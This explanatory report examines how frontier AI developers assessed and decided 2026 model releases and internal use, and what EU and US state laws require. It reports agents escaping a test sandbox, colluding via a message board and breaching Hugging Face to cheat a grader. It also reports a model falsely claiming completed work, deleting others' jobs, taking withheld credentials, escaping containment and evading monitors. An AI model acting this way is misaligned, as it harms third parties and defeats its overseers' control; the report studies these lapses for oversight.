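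Before releasing its downloadable gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to judge whether safeguards were strong enough by taking the attacker's role. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles with a set of software tools.

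The resulting model generally did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached the High threshold in either field. It did slightly better in biology than models people could already download, but did not substantially advance what was possible. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

The study was a much better test than measuring how often the original model refused. The comparison with o3 matters more because it used a fixed threshold, whereas the comparison with other downloadable models can justify a series of releases that each add a little danger. Both comparisons date from 2025, but the weights remain available to anyone who later finds a better way to train them.

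Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous abilities by leaving material about attacks or weapons out of its training data. But much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which developers could hardly remove without making the model much less useful to legitimate users.

Leaving material out of the training data should be harder to undo than refusal training, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, not just make the model willing to use it. But much of that knowledge is public. To estimate the worst case, a developer would have to train the model on the missing material and test it again.

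## Who decides on release, and what have the assessments led to?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision to release a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. Google DeepMind does not name the people who decide. In 2026, outcomes ranged from general release to cancellation shortly before a planned launch, and the companies' written rules determined few of these outcomes.

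### The people who decide

At OpenAI, staff compile test results in a Capabilities Report, which goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders from several departments. The group judges whether the model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or outside tests. For a model that has reached a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

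Leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without it. OpenAI writes in its framework that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the chair and members to one-year terms. These rules leave the group in a weak position to oppose a launch. But employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so leadership could not easily hide from its staff that it had overruled the group.

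OpenAI's board can reverse leadership's decision on a release. Since restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a corporation that runs the business and a nonprofit that oversees it. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require extra protections or halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in court that it had formally requested delays twice and had delayed other models by asking for more information. He reported no pushback from the company. Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or why. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. Kolter is the only member of the nonprofit's board who does not also sit on the corporation's board.

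According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, whose staff do the work underlying its risk assessments. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Anthropic's procedure centres on the risk report. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, specialists draft the report and colleagues look for gaps in its evidence and reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then judge whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. Anthropic generally follows the same process when it updates a risk assessment in a system card.

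Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve a risk report in advance only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. The trust can also demand an outside review of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers.

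Anthropic's staff provide a further check. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, and nearly all the rest receive a version with few redactions. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one board member receives any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

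Google's framework gives the least detail. An "appropriate governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable before release, but Google DeepMind does not say who belongs to it, who appoints them or who could overrule them. The same body can let a small group of trusted testers use a model before the full assessment of its dangerous abilities, if it considers the risk acceptable.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
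|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Specialists, with comments from colleagues | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a person they designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed governance body |
| Who else can stop a release | The board and the nonprofit's safety committee | The board and the trust, if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks | Not stated |
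| Who can change the rules | Leadership, on the group's advice | The board, after consulting the trust | Unnamed governance bodies review changes |

OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for each major deployment decision, with redactions where necessary. Anthropic includes a section on the release decision in every system card, and must disclose each redaction in a risk report. Google aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses a serious, unaddressed danger to the public. None of the three promises to publish the internal advice or objections its decision-makers received. Outsiders can therefore read a company's reasons for a release without learning whether its own experts agreed with them.

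### What each rule would forbid

OpenAI and Google share a basic rule that a model reaching a dangerous threshold must have adequate safeguards before release. Anthropic's main rule concerns the overall level of risk. Its risk reports must state how much risk remains and explain whether the benefits justify it.

| Hypothetical model | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps novices make known biological weapons and has no filters | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
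| The same model with filters that the company considers adequate | Allowed | Allowed, with a safety case | Allowed |
| Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself | Forbidden without sufficient safeguards, which must also cover development | Forbidden without adequate safeguards, if it reaches the critical level | No specific rule |
| Reaches no threshold but often deceives its users | No rule in the framework | Allowed under the framework | Allowed if the company accepts the overall risk |

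The threshold rule is clear about a model with no safeguards but much less clear about a model with some, because the company decides what counts as adequate. The rule therefore could not stop a company that sincerely overestimated its own safeguards. It is still useful because it requires a company to build safeguards, test them and write down an argument before releasing a dangerous model.

OpenAI's strictest rule, which applies to Critical models, requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is one of the few commitments by a developer to stop work rather than just add protections. The rule appears only in OpenAI's voluntary framework. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI left it out of the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for legal purposes.

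Under Anthropic's rule, no level of risk automatically prevents a model's release. Even if a risk report rated the danger as high, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could conclude that the benefits were greater and release the model. However, the rule can cover combinations of risks that thresholds miss. A model that fell just short of four separate thresholds would pass a threshold test, but Anthropic could still judge its total risk too high.

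In one of the policy's firmer commitments, Anthropic promises to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, so the unfiltered weapons model in the table would break its rules. But the policy's most ambitious protections are only recommendations to the whole industry.

### When competitors are less careful

All three companies allow their competitors' conduct to affect their decisions. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

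Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous attempts and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 90%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 91% if it met the other conditions. Nine times as many attempts would then succeed against its model, though attackers would still do slightly better with the rival's. If the rival had the same clause, it could not respond by lowering its own figure, because it would have to stay above OpenAI's 91%. The clause therefore keeps two companies that both follow it from repeatedly undercutting each other, but one careless company could still lead the others to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level.

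Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. The Safety Advisory Group routinely considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI must make an announcement only when it formally lowers its requirements. Google also considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it assesses residual risk, but its framework doesn't require it to announce this or to stay ahead of the weakest competitor.

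Anthropic's clauses mostly do the opposite, requiring more caution in certain circumstances. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development or release.

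Neither promise to delay would apply in the case that seems most dangerous, a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and its competitors would not all be safe. Anthropic would have to disclose how its competitors' risks affected its reasoning, and get approval from the board and the trust if those risks played a major role. It also says it would "strongly consider" a pause even where no clause requires one.

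The company argues that stopping alone could make things worse. If careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, but it applies most strongly to a long pause by a company whose competitors are only weeks behind, and much less to a delay of a few weeks to repair a known weakness.

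The promises to delay have not yet applied, because Anthropic has concluded that its models do not cross the research threshold. In July it also made the threshold harder to reach by clarifying that AI progress must speed up. If AI does much of the research but progress stays constant because other sources of progress have slowed, the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic reasons that there is less cause to expect runaway acceleration in this case. That may be right, but the clarification means that Anthropic could depend heavily on AI for its research before the promises took effect.

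### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's main concern about Claude Mythos Preview was its hacking ability. The company judged all four risks listed in its policy to be acceptable. It concluded, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would remain low even if it made the model available to everyone.

On 7 April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, and restricted them to cybersecurity work. The policy would also have allowed it to release the model generally, wait for better filters, or keep the model for its own staff. Anthropic said it chose a limited release so that defenders could use the model first, because the same abilities would help attackers exploit flaws if everyone had it.

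In a footnote, Anthropic states that its decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". This can be read as reassuring, since the company was more careful than its rules required and gave up general sales of its best model. But it also means that the rules, which don't list hacking, would not have stopped a less cautious leadership from releasing the model to everyone.

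Anthropic explains clearly why it did not choose general release, but says much less about the alternatives. The system card's account of the decision does not cover how the company chose its partners, or how it weighed their head start against the position of organisations outside the programme, whose software the model might also have helped to repair. This was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it did not make generally available, and without it the public would have had far less evidence for judging the decision.

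### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. In April it had said it hoped to do so once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, and on 9 June it announced that the safeguards were robust enough.

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two configurations. Fable 5, the public version, sends flagged requests on hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which doesn't have the hacking safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected life scientists a version with the hacking safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones.

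Splitting the model in this way lets a company make different release decisions for different groups of users, which is an advantage over a single yes or no. But it also makes safety depend almost entirely on the safeguards. Most attackers could not misuse Mythos Preview because they had no access to it. Anyone who can pay for Fable 5 can use the same underlying model as the Mythos 5 partners, and only the safeguards restrict what they can do with it. Anthropic knew at launch that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

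Anthropic rerouted most biology and chemistry requests, partly because a skill the model showed in testing could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The company had tested whether the model could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus was a harmless one used to deliver gene therapy, and the results were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised them. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task.

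Anthropic could instead have delayed Fable 5 until it had built filters that separated dangerous biology from ordinary biology. But it wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Given a decision to launch in June, broad filters were the right choice, because they mainly reduced the model's usefulness, not its safety. Anthropic did not explain, however, why June was better than August. It mentioned the model's benefits for science, yet scientists were among those the filters affected most.

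Not every limit at launch was a safety measure. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay for their use, because it expected very high demand and was unsure of its computing capacity. A staged release can look cautious when the company is simply short of chips. (Anthropic later suspended access to both models for a time and then restored it.)

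### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision on Astra took about four weeks and came after a serious accident, the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed in July. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, although Astra was not involved in the breach. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day.

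On 18 August OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which describes how it would strengthen monitoring, alignment and the security of its research systems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework. It restarted a large run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical verdict on 1 September, and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

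OpenAI chose to release Astra in phases, as its *GPT-6 Astra* describes. A limited set of organisations received the model first, and all paying ChatGPT users were to follow over the next few days. For advanced hacking work, a small group of testers got access before the company's programme for defenders did. OpenAI could instead have held Astra back until it had published the new framework, or given it only to vetted defenders, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview.

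The limit on advanced hacking gives far more protection than the staggered launch. A few days with a limited set of customers may reveal an obvious fault, but that is too little time to learn much about rare misbehaviour or patient attackers. OpenAI also accepted that its safeguards would at first interrupt more legitimate work than it wanted, much as Anthropic had with Fable 5.

The hardest part of the decision was that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for oversight. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledged this and gave several reasons for going ahead. It said the worrying results came largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to hide. Astra also broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in OpenAI's alignment tests, and the company had found no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside ordinary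 text.

These are reasonable grounds for thinking that Astra rarely hides anything in normal use. They are weaker grounds for releasing a model with Critical hacking ability, because the evidence that the model is well aligned depends partly on the same visibility into its reasoning. In the overview, the company did not explain why visibility declined or how much further it could fall before the company would refuse to release a model.

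Not For Private Gain makes a different criticism, that OpenAI rated Astra as Critical without having updated its framework. OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to publish an update before any model reached that level, because it had not yet set safeguards for such models. The critics conclude that the company was improvising its protections when it needed them.

OpenAI can fairly reply that it did what its framework required, which was to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It restarted the large training run only after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and the framework didn't oblige it to publish them first. The rule also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for weeks. But standards are set in advance so that a company can't adjust them to fit the model it wants to release. OpenAI set this one when Astra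 was nearly finished, and outsiders had no earlier version to compare it with.

### From general release to cancellation

Later in September, OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) described the outcome as a likely delay. OpenAI released a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later.

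This is the clearest sign that propensity tests can stop a release as well as describe it. OpenAI's framework has no separate threshold for misalignment, but it requires safeguards against misbehaviour by models that are dangerous in other ways, so it could have supported the same decision. The case also counts against the suspicion that companies always find a reason to launch, since the company gave up a planned product after a bad result.

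| Outcome | Example | Main reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| General release, with risky requests sent to a weaker model | Fable 5 | The safeguards were now robust enough |
| Release in phases, with advanced hacking limited to vetted users | GPT-6 Astra | The safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm |
| Release of a less restricted version to vetted users | Mythos 5 | Defenders and researchers need abilities that the public version blocks |
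| Release to selected partners only | Mythos Preview | Defenders should benefit before attackers do |
| Cancellation of a planned release | GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests |

Companies therefore have many more options than releasing a model or withholding it. Most outcomes in the table concern who gets which abilities and how soon, and a company can move a model from one outcome to another as its safeguards improve. Mythos-level ability went from selected partners to the general public in nine weeks. A limited release often gives the company and its partners more time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

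The public is likely to know least about the models that performed worst in risk assessments. Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a cancelled model may never get one. Outsiders then cannot compare its scores with those of the models the company released, which would best show how much risk the company will accept.

### Benefits and commercial pressure

The companies' rules treat benefits differently. Anthropic must explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Google writes that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". OpenAI's rule does not mention benefits, and the test is whether safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. One advantage of this rule is that expected revenue cannot formally justify a greater danger. But any release of a dangerous model leaves some risk, so OpenAI probably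 considers what the model is worth when it decides whether the risk has been reduced "sufficiently", and nobody outside the company can examine that judgment.

None of the three releases came with an estimate of the benefits. Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do for defenders and what Fable 5 could do for science, but did not compare the size of these gains with that of the risks. OpenAI wrote that it wanted the benefits of AI to be widely accessible. In its announcements of 1 and 3 September, it did not report what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended, whether anyone had objected, or whether the nonprofit's committee had reviewed the launch.

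Commercial pressure is even harder to see. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and that two recently appointed directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The restructuring agreements require the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. The rule is strict, but the mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that an early release serves it.

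Anthropic thinks it can reduce the danger from AI partly by remaining one of the leading developers, which takes money and customers. If it is right, a successful launch serves both its commercial and its safety goals. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which goal determined a release date, and the people who made the decision may not be sure either.

The companies' costly decisions are better evidence of their motives than their statements are. OpenAI paused training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview for two months. But withholding Mythos Preview may have cost Anthropic less than it seems, because the model was more than twice as expensive to use as Fable 5 and fewer customers would have bought it.

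Jackson gives OpenAI credit for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in its policy that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI says that it will slow down when its protections are insufficient, and it did so in August and September. Jackson's objection would apply even if all of these decisions were correct, because it concerns who has the authority to make them.

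## What is assessed before a company's own staff use a model?

A model can do serious damage before anyone decides whether to release it. During training, it works on computers connected to the developer's network. Once staff start using it, they may let it run code, read internal messages and help build its successor. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that a model in development may not have finished its safety training, and that developers deliberately switch off the filters customers get when they test its hacking ability. If the test environment leaks, outsiders are exposed to a model with fewer protections than the one customers use.

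Anthropic used to let staff use a new model version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added formal checks before internal use.

### A day of testing for Mythos Preview

In February, Anthropic kept an early version of Claude Mythos Preview away from its internal coding agents for 24 hours, which it had never done with a model before. Alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They repeated the automated audits, including a variant that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed the results before lifting the block, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

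Anthropic found no evidence that the model had coherent goals of its own. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and once told a user about malicious instructions in its system prompt. However, it was better than its predecessor at finishing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs.

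The worst behaviour appeared only after the review. When a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation job, it shut down all similar jobs, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time it posted internal material on a public website against the user's wishes. In several cases it obtained passwords or similar credentials that Anthropic had withheld. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions, and acknowledged that it had not known how risky those versions were when it first let staff use them.

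Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed this. The model that conducts the audits is poor at simulating very long working sessions, where the trouble occurred. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work that the whole company would give the model, and they concentrated on blatant failures because they had only 24 hours. Testing can also miss rare incidents. If a serious incident happens once in 100,000 sessions, a test of 10,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of missing it.

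Anthropic calls the review a "coarse go/no-go check" and plans to repeat it. The review is useful because it could catch a model that readily steals its own weights. But the best evidence of how a model behaves at work comes from using it for work, and the review is supposed to decide whether to allow that use.

Limiting a model's early internal use partly solves this problem. With a later internal model, known as Model 2, Anthropic first allowed limited use in places with better controls. thezvi welcomes this but notes that the review before internal use is much shorter than the one before release, consists mostly of discussions among key staff, and relies largely on tests of older versions. He suggests that if internal use poses the greatest danger, the main review should perhaps come before it.

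### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI never intended to release the model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it Internal Model 1 and says it is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. In July, OpenAI was testing both models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents that were stuck on their tasks found flaws in a shared internal service. They used the service to leave messages for one another and to get online, then searched other companies' systems for answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained credentials and some private data.

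No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to pass the test, and some of its tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

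OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier, as OpenAI's technical report on the incident recounts:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
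| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to the breach the next day |

The last alert came six days after the main intrusion ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have prompted an earlier response.

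The trouble started during training runs in May, when agents set up the first message board. The agents that rebuilt it in July had been trained while the first one was in use. OpenAI also found that some of the training had rewarded complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files. The breach happened while OpenAI was still testing the model, so a review just before staff got access would have come too late to prevent any of this.

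The versions of OpenAI's models that customers use have protections that these agents lacked. In later experiments, models attacked infrastructure outside the task over 100 times less often when OpenAI gave them ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A filter that blocks hacking has to be off during a hacking test, or the test would measure the filter. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff would not have invalidated the result. OpenAI already ran such monitors on most of its internal coding agents, though not on these tests.

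OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring of this behaviour during the investigation, so the incident is an easy case for the monitors. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and in June the staff who received one let the test continue.

### Two pauses and a staged review

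OpenAI's new rules address that failure. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Now, when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The monitoring covers all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. For Astra, it covers all tool use, including everyday staff work. On 7 August OpenAI also announced encryption and other stronger protections for model weights, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements. It introduced alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, and a period of restricted use before wider access.

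The larger August pause stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety. While its largest planned run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. It said the work had caused significant costs and delays.

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted a large run, another internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filtering. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

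An escape so soon after the restart is strong evidence that the August repairs were incomplete. But OpenAI responded more cautiously this time, stopping the work for 11 days. In July, it let hacking tests resume two days after finding the compromised service.

During the September pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing reinforcement learning on any leading model. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of earlier misalignment. Developers usually discuss safety cases in connection with release, but this proposal would require one before training could continue.

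OpenAI then moved its training environments offline and had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. The exercise proved necessary, but finding several weaknesses is also a reason to expect more. OpenAI now runs such tests continually.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by staff) and external deployment. A model needs a review before each of the two deployments. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. Once staff have access, it relies more on alignment tests and close monitoring, because a fully contained model would be of little use to them. A central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

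That should fix the fault that TechSpot reported, but the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor gives the order. In July, OpenAI took 11 days after the agents returned to the internet to realise that something was badly wrong, so faster detection would have prevented far more harm than a faster switch.

### How much of the work anyone watches

A short review will miss rare behaviour, so both companies depend on monitoring once staff have access. When OpenAI redeployed one internal model with a new monitoring system, it replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The system detected considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' computing jobs for no good reason. The attempt did no harm, but the Hugging Face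 incident also began with an agent exploring where it had no reason to be.

Anthropic's monitoring of internal use was uneven. As of July, one monitor checked every answer involving extended reasoning from the most common coding agents, but the sampling rate was 0.2% for some other internal traffic in which models used tools. ai.rud.is reports that the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If that sampling were random, a model could misbehave about 350 times before there was an even chance that the monitor had checked one instance. Staff examined about 50 suspicious cases a week by hand.

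Anthropic neither logged nor monitored one employee's AI use. That employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started helpers with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents from the damage. It believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

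OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real websites. thezvi takes this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company responded by pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review when most training had resumed. It also extended monitoring to most other internal work by agents and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

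### Models that never get a system card

Model 2 is the best-documented example of a model used inside a company but not released. Anthropic's August risk report described it as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. On CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose problems that Anthropic's engineers had previously solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Staff use both heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release and that Model 2 is one of them.

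This explains why the model exists but not why Anthropic is withholding it. thezvi suggests it may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or too likely to help competitors. Each reason would mean something different for the public, and the company's statement is compatible with all three.

Outsiders know this because Anthropic's risk reports cover important internal models as well as released ones. But the reports come out only every few months, and the August one described the situation a month earlier. They also give much less detail about a single model than a system card of 200 pages or more. The public learned about OpenAI's Internal Model 1 because it had helped break into another company. Legal duties to report may not cover every internal model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for compliance, covers them only in some cases, and The Next Web's *OpenAI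 says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European reporting rules may not apply to the model that did most of the damage.

Even a direct request from a legislator may not get full answers from a company. After Anthropic answered questions about its incidents, the office of US Rep. Casar sent a follow-up letter listing what the company had not fully answered. It asked whether the three known incidents were the only ones, which internal systems a compromised model could reach, and how close one model had come to obtaining money. A system card would not normally answer such questions either, since they concern the company's own systems as well as the model.

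Companies may keep more models in-house. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

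OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The employees' fears are hard to assess without the underlying test results, but Anthropic's answer fits the events of the summer, when a model that no customer used did the most damage. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but the company still benefits from the model's work and, as with a cancelled release, the public gets no system card.

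## What does the law require these documents to contain?

Developers began publishing system cards voluntarily, but the law now requires parts of them. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to assess severe risks and report to a regulator. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. These laws mostly let the company decide whether a model is safe enough to release. But in June 2026 the US government used export-control law, which is unrelated to system cards, to cut off access to a model Anthropic had released three days earlier.

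### The European report to a regulator

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this means a risk that is specific to highly capable models and could spread widely, harming public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a figure now under review.

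RGPD's *Article 55* sets out the main duties. Developers must test their models with state-of-the-art methods, including attacks on the models, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, release and use. They must also track and report serious incidents.

The Act doesn't specify in detail how to do this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that developers can sign up to. A company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Signing doesn't prove compliance, but it gives the Commission's AI Office a standard to check the company against.

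Under the Code, a developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and starts again. It must complete this process before the model goes on the market. In its safety framework, the developer must define levels of risk, justify them, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level it has reached so far. It must also state whether outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to proceed.

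The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the model and how the developer assessed and reduced its risks, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. The developer must justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to go ahead. Published system cards usually don't contain all of this.

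The developer must send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, and the public gets at most a summary. If the developer is acting in good faith and provides the main justification on time, it can deliver the full version up to 15 working days later. The report is therefore not an application for permission. If the regulator receives it on release day, it can question the reasoning only once people are already using the model.

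### What California and New York make public

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version is closer to California's law than the earlier one was and shares some of its key definitions, but that other provisions still differ markedly.

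The final text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The fullest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. At or before release, they must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of four things:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk
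- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- any other steps they took to follow their own safety framework

California requires the same summaries. Both laws let developers include them in a system card instead of creating a new document.

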